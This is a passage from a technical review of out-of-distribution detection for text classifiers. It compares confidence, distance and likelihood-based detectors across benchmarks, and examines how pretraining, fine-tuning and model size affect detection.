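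Confidence corrections learned on one task sometimes transfer to others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to estimate their confidence better on maths problems, and they were also better calibrated on three other sets of questions than with most competing methods. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction for token probabilities that worked well on in-distribution data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when the type of maths problem changed.

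For a system that abstains, it matters more that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested this on models that find names of companies and other entities in text. MSP from an encoder (a model of the BERT type) ranked correct answers above errors with an AUROC of 92% on ID data, but only 63% and 62% on two shifted datasets. The AUROC for a less accurate generative model's confidence fell from 80% to 69% and 72%, so on the shifted data its confidence was better than the encoder's at separating correct answers from errors.

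Confidence can still be useful in a new domain, however. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, applied a RoBERTa sentiment classifier trained on tweets to 5,000 Yelp reviews. Its ECE was only 0.056, and its accuracy was 82.2%. Rejecting the 14% of reviews with confidence below 60% raised accuracy to 88.9% on the rest, and only 41.3% of the rejected answers were right. Shroff chose the threshold on the same reviews, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Some of the low-confidence errors may also have occurred because the classifier could answer "neutral", which was always wrong on this dataset. Even so, MSP picked out many of the wrong labels, which is more useful to someone running a review classifier than recognising that the reviews didn't come from Twitter.

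## Comparisons of detectors taken from image research and applied to text

Detectors can use many scores besides confidence and likelihood. Image researchers have designed dozens of post-hoc detectors, and Baran and colleagues ran eight of them on text. Three were maximum softmax probability (MSP), the energy score and k-nearest-neighbour distance. The other five are explained briefly below.

### Five more detectors

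ReAct is meant to make the classifier less overconfident on OOD inputs. It caps unusually large values in the embedding before the last layer turns it into logits, then computes the energy score. DICE instead keeps the last-layer weights that contribute most to the logits on training data and sets the rest to zero.

GradNorm compares the prediction with equal probabilities for all classes and measures the resulting gradient in the last layer. A confident prediction differs greatly from equal probabilities, so it produces a large gradient, which GradNorm treats as a sign of in-distribution data. The gradient also grows with the magnitude of the embedding.

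For each class, KL-matching averages the class probabilities of the ID examples that the classifier assigns to that class. It then scores a new input by how far the input's probabilities are from the closest average, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the embedding with the logits. It finds the main directions in which training embeddings vary, and measures how much of a new embedding lies outside them. This leftover part, suitably scaled, becomes the logit $v(x)$ of an imaginary "OOD" class:

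$$
S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = -\,\frac{e^{v(x)}}{e^{v(x)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}
$$

Suppose two inputs both have logits of 3, 1 and 0, but the first has a virtual logit of 1 and the second has a virtual logit of 4. MSP is 84% for both, but the imaginary class gets a probability of 10% for the first and 70% for the second, so ViM can separate them. Ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by the energy score minus $v(x)$.

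### News headlines against other texts

For their first scenario, Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on HuffPost headlines from seven news categories. They trained it five times with different random seeds and took each detector's settings from its original paper. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. The last two rows use headlines made of random words.

| OOD texts | MSP | Energy | ReAct | GradNorm | KL-matching | DICE | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
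|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten other news categories | 74.2 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.2 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 54.0 | 60.9 | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| SST-2 film-review extracts | 84.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Yelp business reviews | 95.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
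| Texts in other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 69.3 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| Random words, ID categories | 59.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 60.7 | 67.6 |
| Random words, other categories | 80.5 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 60.4 | 86.1 | 88.7 |

Nearest-neighbour distance performed best in every row, although its lead over ViM on the other news categories was no larger than the variation between seeds. Its gain over MSP was largest on tweets, where FPR95 fell from 77% to 34%.

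Real headlines from other categories remained difficult for every detector. Even ViM, which had the lowest FPR95 on them, accepted 72% as ID. The headlines average only ten words, and the classifier put just 82% of the ID headlines in the right category, so the categories probably overlap a good deal.

ViM did surprisingly badly on IMDB, with an FPR95 of 87% compared with 2% for the energy score. Since ViM is in effect the energy score minus the virtual logit, the virtual logit must have cancelled a useful signal in the energy score. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM works poorly when a model trained on short texts is given long ones. ViM did worse than MSP only on IMDB and Yelp, whose reviews average 231 and 133 words respectively.

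### Detectors that did worse than the baseline

DICE and KL-matching had a lower AUROC than MSP in every row and in all 12 pairs of the second scenario. The formula for KL-matching suggests a reason for its lower score. If a two-class classifier averages 98% confidence on the reviews it calls favourable, a review with 98% confidence has a divergence of 0, one with 95% has 0.016 and one with 99.99% has 0.020, so the method treats the most confident prediction as the most unusual of the three.

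This would also explain why, in the second scenario, with IMDB as ID data and Yelp as OOD data, KL-matching had an AUROC of only 32%, against 76% for MSP, yet both had an FPR95 of 92.3%. In the example above, overconfidence can raise the divergence to at most about 0.020, while low confidence can raise it much further. With a threshold that rejects the most unusual 5% of ID reviews, KL-matching may therefore reject the same low-confidence reviews as MSP, even though it ranks the rest in a different order.

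DICE's results are harder to explain. Its settings came from image networks whose final embeddings usually contain no negative values. RoBERTa's embeddings can contain them, so the recommended share of weights to remove may have been wrong for text. Baran and colleagues did not search for better settings and list this as a limitation. Their results are good evidence against using DICE on text with its default settings, but weaker evidence against the method itself.

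ReAct stayed within 0.7 points of the energy score on all 20 pairs. Capping large values at the recommended level evidently made little difference to the ranking.

### Semantic and background shift

The second scenario separates the two kinds of shift. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues trained on the computing, politics or sports groups of 20 Newsgroups and used the other two topics as OOD data. For background shift, they paired the IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp sentiment datasets in every order. Averaging their AUROC figures over the six pairs of each kind gives:

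| Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| Energy | 95.7% | 81.3% |
| ReAct | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm | 95.2% | 72.2% |
| KL-matching | 78.2% | 49.7% |
| DICE | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| ViM | 98.1% | 91.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.6% | 92.3% |

Baran and colleagues found that Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP under semantic shift but not under background shift. On the newsgroup data, the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 45% to 25%, and ViM lowered it to 10%.

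The kind of shift may not be the cause, however, because the number of classes changed too. The newsgroup classifiers had four or five classes, and the sentiment classifiers all had two. With two classes, training moves the two sets of output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the logits end up close to $d/2$ and $-d/2$, where $d$ is the gap between them. The energy score is then

$$
S_{\text{energy}}(x) \approx \log\left(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}\right)
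$$

This score rises with $d$, as does MSP, so the two rank inputs in nearly the same order whatever the shift. Their AUROCs differed by at most 1.1 points on the six sentiment pairs. GradNorm's confidence term also follows MSP when there are two classes, so its poor results must come from the size of the embedding.

The tweets support this reading. They cover similar topics to the headlines in a different style, which is partly a background shift. On them, the energy score beat MSP by 10 points with a seven-class classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe a similar case in image research in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They note that MSP and the largest raw logit often perform alike on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, while the raw logit can do much better when there are many classes. Testing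 background shift on a text classifier with many classes would help show whether this reading is correct.

Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which don't depend on the logits alone, did much better on the reviews. With IMDB as ID data and Yelp as OOD data, FPR95 was 92% for MSP, 15% for nearest neighbours and 8% for ViM. Detection was harder with SST-2 as the training set. With IMDB reviews as OOD data, nearest-neighbour distance, the most reliable detector in the benchmark, had a higher AUROC than MSP (87% against 83%) but also a higher, and therefore worse, FPR95 (88% against 78%).

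### Do the classifiers treat text as a bag of words?

Baran and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa still tends to classify text like a bag-of-words model, by the words it contains regardless of their order, because the detectors mostly failed to flag headlines made of random words from the ID categories. MSP had an AUROC of 59.0%. Nearest-neighbour distance had 67.6%, but still accepted 86% of the nonsense headlines at the usual threshold.

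The conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate word order. Baran and colleagues pooled all the words in a category and drew new headlines of the same lengths from the pool, rather than rearranging the words within each headline. A nonsense sports headline might therefore combine a tennis player, a football injury and a swimming record. This changes the combination of words as well as their order, and a new combination would affect the score from a true bag-of-words model. If they had only rearranged each headline, such a model would have given it the same score as the original, and AUROC would have been 50%.

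In the other half of the experiment, by contrast, random words from the unseen categories were easier to detect than real headlines from those categories. AUROC rose from 74.2% to 80.5% for MSP and from 80.1% to 88.7% for nearest neighbours. The classifier's output therefore depends on more than which category the words come from.

How much a classifier learns about word order also depends on its task. Vocabulary is usually enough to tell sports news from politics, so a topic classifier can do well without learning much about word order. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another has to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The finding is still a reason not to rely on a topic classifier to reject garbled input, such as badly scanned documents. Checking the text's perplexity under a language model would probably catch more of it.

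### The same datasets with different results

Although *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also used MSP with RoBERTa-base on the six sentiment pairs, the two sets of results are not close.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP, Baran and colleagues | MSP, Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 83.2% | 66.2% |
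| SST-2 | Yelp | 75.7% | 57.5% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 91.6% | 85.9% |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With Yelp as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, it is 17.7 points, while the standard deviation across Baran and colleagues' five runs is only 0.5 points.

Training length is a possible cause. Arora and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100, stopped after ten passes without improvement and kept the best version. However, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, found that longer fine-tuning generally makes detection worse. If that applied here, Baran and colleagues' figures would be lower than Arora and colleagues', but they are higher.

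However, the number of passes through the training data is a poor measure of training when the datasets differ in size. Baran and colleagues trained on a random sample of 50,000 Yelp reviews. If Arora and colleagues used the standard training set of 560,000, their three passes covered as many reviews as about 34 passes through the smaller sample. Their classifier may well have had more training, and it was more accurate on its own test data (98.2% against 96.9%). A classifier trained on more kinds of business review may also stay more confident on film reviews.

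The two studies used different test data for SST-2. Baran and colleagues divided 68,221 texts into training, validation and test sets. That is the combined size of the standard training and validation sets, and most of the standard training set consists of phrases cut from longer sentences. Their SST-2 texts average under ten words, and some test phrases may come from the same sentence as a training phrase. Arora and colleagues tested on the standard validation set, which contains whole sentences. This difference can't explain the gap between Yelp and IMDB, since neither dataset is SST-2.

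Only a rerun that changed one factor at a time could show what caused the gap. The gap is more than three times the 5-point advantage that nearest neighbours had over MSP on the same pair in Baran and colleagues' own experiment, so comparing one paper's new detector with another paper's baseline could easily make the worse detector look better.

### Mahalanobis distance on text

Baran and colleagues left out Mahalanobis distance, which other text researchers have studied closely. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compares it with MSP and the likelihood ratio on three intent datasets, including CLINC150, a set of 150 intents by Larson and colleagues. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs.

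| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 91.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| LSTM (recurrent network), MSP | 90.9% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4% | 97.7% | 83.5% |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

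With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all three datasets, and on CLINC150 it cut FPR95 from 12.5% to 7.3%. But the choice of model often mattered more than the choice of score. On ROSTD, replacing the LSTM with RoBERTa raised MSP's AUROC by nearly 26 points, and then replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance added half a point.

The embeddings help explain this. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa model, the centres of the CLINC150 classes had an average cosine similarity of 0, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Individual requests had a similarity of 0.96 with their own class centre. The convolutional network's class centres were more alike, at 0.35. Tight, well-separated clusters suit a detector that measures distance to the nearest class. On SNIPS, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance made the convolutional network worse, and its results varied widely between runs.

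The remaining errors were mostly requests close to a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is labeled OOD even though CLINC150 has a weather intent.

Colombo and colleagues tested more models on sentiment, topic and question classification. With BERT, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 95.9% against 89.6% for MSP. With RoBERTa, the figures were 91.7% and 91.4%, so the advantage almost disappeared. Even for a fixed pair of scores, then, a result on one pretrained model need not hold on another. (The method can also work without class labels, and *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, from 2021, uses Mahalanobis distances as features in that setting.)

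### Data depth and the choice of layer

Mahalanobis distance assumes bell-shaped clusters. Colombo and colleagues avoid this with data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of other points. They draw $m$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and calculate

$$
D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\{F_j(x),\, 1-F_j(x)\}
$$

Here $F_j(x)$ is the share of training embeddings that lie no further along direction $u_j$ than the new embedding. If 40% lie on one side of the new embedding and 60% on the other, that direction contributes 0.40. If the new embedding lies beyond all of them, it contributes 0. OOD texts should have a low average contribution.

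The detector TRUSTED averages a text's embeddings from all the model's layers, then measures the depth of that average among training texts of the predicted class. It reached an average AUROC of 97.0%, against 93.8% for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer, 89.9% for the energy score and 89.7% for MSP. These averages cover three pretrained models, four ID datasets, three seeds and five stages of fine-tuning, so they are much less likely to depend on one lucky run.

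Depth alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the last layer, depth scored 92.6%, slightly below Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the layers raised depth to 97.0% but lowered Mahalanobis distance to 81.2%, perhaps because the averaged embeddings are further from a bell-shaped distribution. However, TRUSTED did worse than Mahalanobis distance on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, scoring 97.6% against 99.0%.

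*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) calculates a score at every layer and combines the scores. Its benchmark, MILTOOD-C, has 27 datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes. The best combination took the highest cosine similarity between the new text and any training text at each layer, then used data depth to judge whether the resulting series of scores was typical. Its average AUROC was 99%, compared with 92% for the same similarity on the last layer alone and 83% for both MSP and energy.

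The highest cosine similarity gives the same ranking as nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$ on embeddings scaled to length 1. The 92% result is therefore consistent with Baran and colleagues' finding that nearest-neighbour methods outperform scores based on logits.

The paper also concludes that the last layer and the logits are poor choices for text, although they work well in vision. Its results only partly support this. Last-layer Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 92%, better than all but one of the ways of combining Mahalanobis scores across layers. The low average for the last layer comes largely from data depth, which scored only 66% there, so how well a layer works depends on the score used with it.

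A newer comparison supports the same point for text generation. In summarisation tests by Hofmann and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on embeddings of the input, with an average FPR95 of 40% against 61%. With the same model and articles, nearest neighbours were slightly ahead on embeddings of the generated summary, at 39% against 42%.

### Do rankings from image benchmarks hold on text?

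Some results carry over from images to text. The energy score greatly reduced FPR95 on newsgroups, similar to what Liu, Owens and colleagues found on images. But DICE and ReAct, which their designers presented as improvements on existing scores for images, brought no benefit on text in Baran and colleagues' benchmark.

Image research has no stable ranking of detectors to transfer to text. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that no method is best on every dataset. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, they studied 28 scores on six image benchmarks and got better results by combining scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study of 56 image networks with the same architecture but different training, in which none of 21 detectors was best in every case.

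The instability followed a pattern in their own experiments. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images differed more from the ID data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly used reconstructions or residuals (the part of an embedding that the main ID directions don't capture).

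ViM uses such a residual, and RoBERTa is also a fine-tuned transformer, so ViM's success on newsgroups fits the image results for transformers quite well. Some of the apparent disagreement between image and text rankings may come from comparing text transformers with older convolutional image networks. Nobody can check this from the existing papers, because that would require results for the same detectors, tuned in the same way, on both image and text transformers.

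Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also predicted which detectors would suit a new image network from measurements of its embeddings, such as how tightly each class clusters. Their method needed no OOD data for the new network, and its shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single choice did. The method seems promising for text because RoBERTa's tight clusters helped Mahalanobis distance so much, but they tested it only on images.

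*SABRE* (2026) identifies a common assumption that a detector that succeeds on a benchmark will also succeed in use. The results on text give little support for this assumption. A developer starting today would do well to try nearest-neighbour distance first, with MSP as a baseline, and to test both on texts the system is likely to receive.

### Comparing AUROCs between images and text

These figures do not show whether text is harder than images, because the answer depends on which out-of-distribution texts are used for the test. With the same headline classifier, MSP's AUROC ranged from 74% on other news categories to 97% on film reviews.

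Image results also vary with how closely the OOD data resemble the ID data. *BootOOD* (2025) summarises evaluations in which post-hoc detectors often stop improving when the OOD images resemble the ID classes. Comparing results on unseen news categories with results on photographs of house numbers would therefore mostly measure how much the OOD data differ from the ID data, rather than the effect of using text instead of images.

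Results can differ widely even on the same dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 75% with MSP on 20 Newsgroups in 2016, while Baran and colleagues later got between 90% and 96%. Baran and colleagues used far stronger classifiers, but their task was also easier because the OOD posts came from entirely different groups of topics.

A fair comparison would need to match the number of classes, the classifier's accuracy, the amount of pretraining and the similarity of the OOD data to the ID data. Similarity is the hardest to match. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort image datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's embedding space, and researchers could do something similar with text embeddings. But a distance of 0.3 may not mean the same thing between two sets of photographs as between two sets of reviews, so people would still have to judge which pairs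 are equally different.

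## What pretraining, fine-tuning and large language models change

Pretrained language models provide the strongest evidence against treating text as a hard case for OOD detection. In some tests, they separate texts from different domains almost without error, even before they are trained to classify. They are much less reliable when the new texts belong to an unseen class within the same domain.

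### From word counts to BERT

Detection on text was often very poor before pretrained transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training 11 classifiers on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, and using maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect texts from five other datasets: one each of newsgroup posts, picture captions and news sentences, and two of sentence pairs. The table shows five of the classifiers.

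| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | AUROC, newsgroup posts | AUROC, average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 17% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec word vectors | 87.5% | 44% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe word vectors | 84.8% | 64% | 72.5% |
| BERT-base | 91.9% | 83% | 88.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6% | 90% | 88.7% |

The bag-of-words classifier was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews.

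Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining data and self-supervised training, such as predicting hidden words, may both help explain the improvement, but they leave the question open. Another difference is that BERT's pretraining covers nearly the whole network, while GloVe supplies only a fixed vector for each word, so the network that combines the words learns only from the film reviews. Accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, since the LSTM classified film reviews more accurately than the convolutional network but was much worse at detection. Nor does the quantity of pretraining text, since the GloVe vectors came from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion.

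### Detection without fine-tuning

Unlike MSP, a distance-based detector needs only embeddings, not a trained classifier. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, therefore tried leaving out fine-tuning. They ran the ID training texts through pretrained RoBERTa-base, stored the embeddings, and measured how far each new text's embedding was from them. They call this zero-shot detection because it doesn't update the model, but it still requires a collection of ID texts.

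The table compares this with the same model after ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning. The figures are FPR95.

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 film-review extracts | 0.0% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
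| 20 Newsgroups | Out-of-scope requests (CLINC150) | 0.0% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 1.2% | 20.6% | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 film-review extracts | 0.4% | 61.8% | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| Some HuffPost news categories | Other HuffPost categories | 93.9% | 46.7% | 84.5% | 46.5% |

Uppaal and colleagues paired 20 Newsgroups with seven OOD datasets. The pretrained model, which had not been trained on the task, had an FPR95 of 0% on six of them.

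The news categories gave the opposite result. With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained model accepted 93.9% of headlines from unseen categories, barely better than random guessing. Uppaal and colleagues had kept near-duplicate categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the data split, so a careless split doesn't explain the result.

### One cluster or many

The embeddings explain both results. In the pretrained model, the centres of the 20 Newsgroups classes lay 1.5 degrees apart on average, while the posts lay 4.3 degrees from their own class centre, so the classes overlapped almost completely in one compact cluster. Texts from another domain landed outside this cluster, but a post on an unseen newsgroup subject would probably land inside it.

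After one pass of fine-tuning, the class centres were about 91 degrees apart and the posts were 19.6 degrees from their own centre. A classifier needs this separation, which also helps to detect unseen classes from the same domain. But fine-tuning replaces one compact cluster with several looser ones. The model then pulls a text from another domain towards one of the classes, which places the text between the clusters, closer to the ID data than before.

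Stopping fine-tuning early can limit the damage to OOD detection. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, a model fine-tuned for one pass had 93.8% accuracy and an FPR95 of 25.4% using Mahalanobis distance. After ten passes, accuracy was 93.9%, but FPR95 had risen to 61.8%. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping early meant a trade-off, because accuracy rose from 79% to 86% between the first pass and the tenth while FPR95 on RTE rose from 22% to 29%.

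Uppaal and colleagues also tried training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained embeddings intact. Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was still only about 61% after 100 passes through the training data.

### What fine-tuning removes

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of embedding on a more balanced set of tests, four with background shift and four with semantic shift. It also used RoBERTa-base. The table gives FPR95, and the last column is for a combined score explained below.

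| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| Tweets, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| HuffPost news | Unseen categories | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AG News | Unseen categories | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
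| ROSTD requests | OOD requests | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 requests | OOD requests | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background shifts and better on all four semantic shifts. Average FPR95 rose from 30% to 81% for background shift and fell from 71% to 34% for semantic shift.

Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning makes background shift harder to detect because it discards information irrelevant to the labels. To test this, they took copies of the model during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained small classifiers to predict from the embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two adjacent words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both became harder to predict and AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

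Two things declining together doesn't prove that one caused the other, so they also tried to preserve the pretrained features. Training the last layer first and then the whole network worked best. This lowered FPR95 on background shift from 81% to 60%, but raised it on semantic shift from 34% to 42%. Their explanation therefore has reasonable support, although the model without fine-tuning was still much better on background shift.

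Differences in text length also make the near-perfect results less impressive. IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as SST-2 extracts, so a detector could separate them by counting words. Many of the texts that Uppaal and colleagues tested against the long newsgroup posts were also short, and the only one of the seven datasets with any errors was IMDB, whose reviews are long. Length can't be the whole explanation, because FPR95 on IMDB was still only 1.2%. But the pretrained embeddings didn't detect every change of domain this well. They wrongly accepted 44% of the OOD texts on tweets and 74% on Wikipedia comments.

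The weakness on unseen classes depends partly on how the detector uses the pretrained model. Chen and colleagues normally used the vector of the special marker token. When they instead averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers, FPR95 fell from 71% to 48% on semantic shift but rose from 30% to 36% on background shift.

### Using both models

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of embedding. Chen and colleagues' combined score, GNOME, calculates the Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained model, $d_{\text{pre}}$, and in the fine-tuned model, $d_{\text{ft}}$. It rescales each by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ID validation texts, then averages them:

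$$
S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)
$$

Without rescaling, the model with the larger distances would dominate the combined score. If a book review is 3 standard deviations further than usual in the pretrained model and 1 standard deviation closer than usual in the fine-tuned model, the combined score is −1. The review is still unusual by this score, but less so than by the pretrained model's score alone.

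GNOME had an average FPR95 of 37% on background shift and 36% on semantic shift. It was slightly worse than the better of the two models in each group, but it avoided the other's very poor results. Averaging the Mahalanobis scores of two separately fine-tuned models, which takes about as much computing, gave 81% and 31%. The benefit therefore comes from combining different kinds of information, and adding a similar model helps little. For a developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect, keeping the original model alongside the classifier seems a sensible use of extra computing.

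### Embeddings from LLaMA

In the LLaMA study, Liu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with much larger models, of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their best simple detector used the cosine similarity between the new text's embedding $h(x)$ and stored ID embeddings $h(x_i)$:

$$
S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i \; \frac{h(x)^{\top} h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert}
$$

Liu and colleagues built near-OOD tests from the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, using half the intents in each domain as ID data and the other half as OOD data. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

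| ID data | OOD data | LLaMA-7B, not fine-tuned | LLaMA-65B, not fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Texts from other tasks | 99.0% (0.6%) | 99.0% (0.7%) | 99.3% (0.5%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | Texts from other tasks | 99.8% (0.0%) | 99.9% (0.0%) | 99.3% (0.7%) |
| Half the banking intents | The other half | 89.1% (58.7%) | 95.6% (20.0%) | 96.4% (14.7%) |
| Half the travel intents | The other half | 88.7% (73.8%) | 97.6% (7.6%) | 97.8% (4.9%) |

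All the models detected far-OOD texts easily. The larger models did better on near-OOD requests, and fine-tuning the smallest one brought it to about the level of the largest. But size doesn't help in every family of models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning did worse than RoBERTa-base on both kinds of shift.

Confidence scores depended on fine-tuning much more than distance-based scores did. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, MSP on LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 44% before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned to answer with class names, and 96% afterward.

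LLaMA also seemed to avoid the damage that fine-tuning did to RoBERTa, possibly because Liu and colleagues trained it to write the class name, as a continuation of its normal task. When they added a classification layer instead and trained on SST-2, detection was worse and the model overfitted more. They also froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, which may have helped preserve the pretrained features. But they left out IMDB when SST-2 was the ID data, since both are sentiment datasets. Their results therefore don't cover background shift with the same classes, where Chen and colleagues saw the greatest damage.

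### Does the shape of the embedding space explain it?

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's success to how widely its embeddings spread out. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two different sentences' embeddings was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa's embeddings therefore all point in nearly the same direction, which Liu and colleagues believe makes them harder to distinguish.

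This is probably only part of the answer, because a detector needs to rank texts correctly, which it can do even when all the similarities are high. For example, adding a third coordinate of 30 to the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.999, but a new text at $(0.9, 0.1, 30)$ is still closer to the first than to the second. In practice, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 99.8% with cosine distance on 20 Newsgroups, the same as LLaMA-7B.

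The difference between the models was much larger on the banking requests. After fine-tuning, cosine distance gave 96% with LLaMA-7B and 79% with RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa usually mistook questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", for questions about the bank balance, while LLaMA mostly distinguished them. Mahalanobis distance corrects for a narrow spread of embeddings, but it also did much worse with RoBERTa (82% against 96%). So LLaMA, which has about 20 times as many parameters, may represent the meaning of similar requests better.

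Liu and colleagues also found that cosine distance worked with very little data. With one training example per class, its AUROC was 99% on 20 Newsgroups and about 91% on banking and travel. Mahalanobis distance fell to 50%, because the spread of a class can't be estimated from one example. In their tests, storing LLaMA-7B's numbers in 8 bits to save memory lowered the AUROC of cosine distance on SST-2 from 99% to 96%, so a developer who compresses a model should retest the detector.

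### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy

A language model can also score a text by its likelihood, and fine-tuning provides a natural likelihood ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original model as the background model and a copy fine-tuned on ID texts as the main one. With the sign arranged so that a high score means ID, their score is

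$$
S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)
$$

The score measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of the text. Fine-tuning a model on legal documents should raise the probability of a new contract a lot and that of a recipe only a little. Earlier background models were trained on scrambled sentences. A pretrained model is a more realistic stand-in for unknown OOD text because it was trained on a vast range of real language.

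The method needs no class labels. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the last two rows, the ID data are genuine messages and the OOD data are spam, none of which the models saw in fine-tuning.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone, AUROC | Ratio, AUROC | Ratio, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
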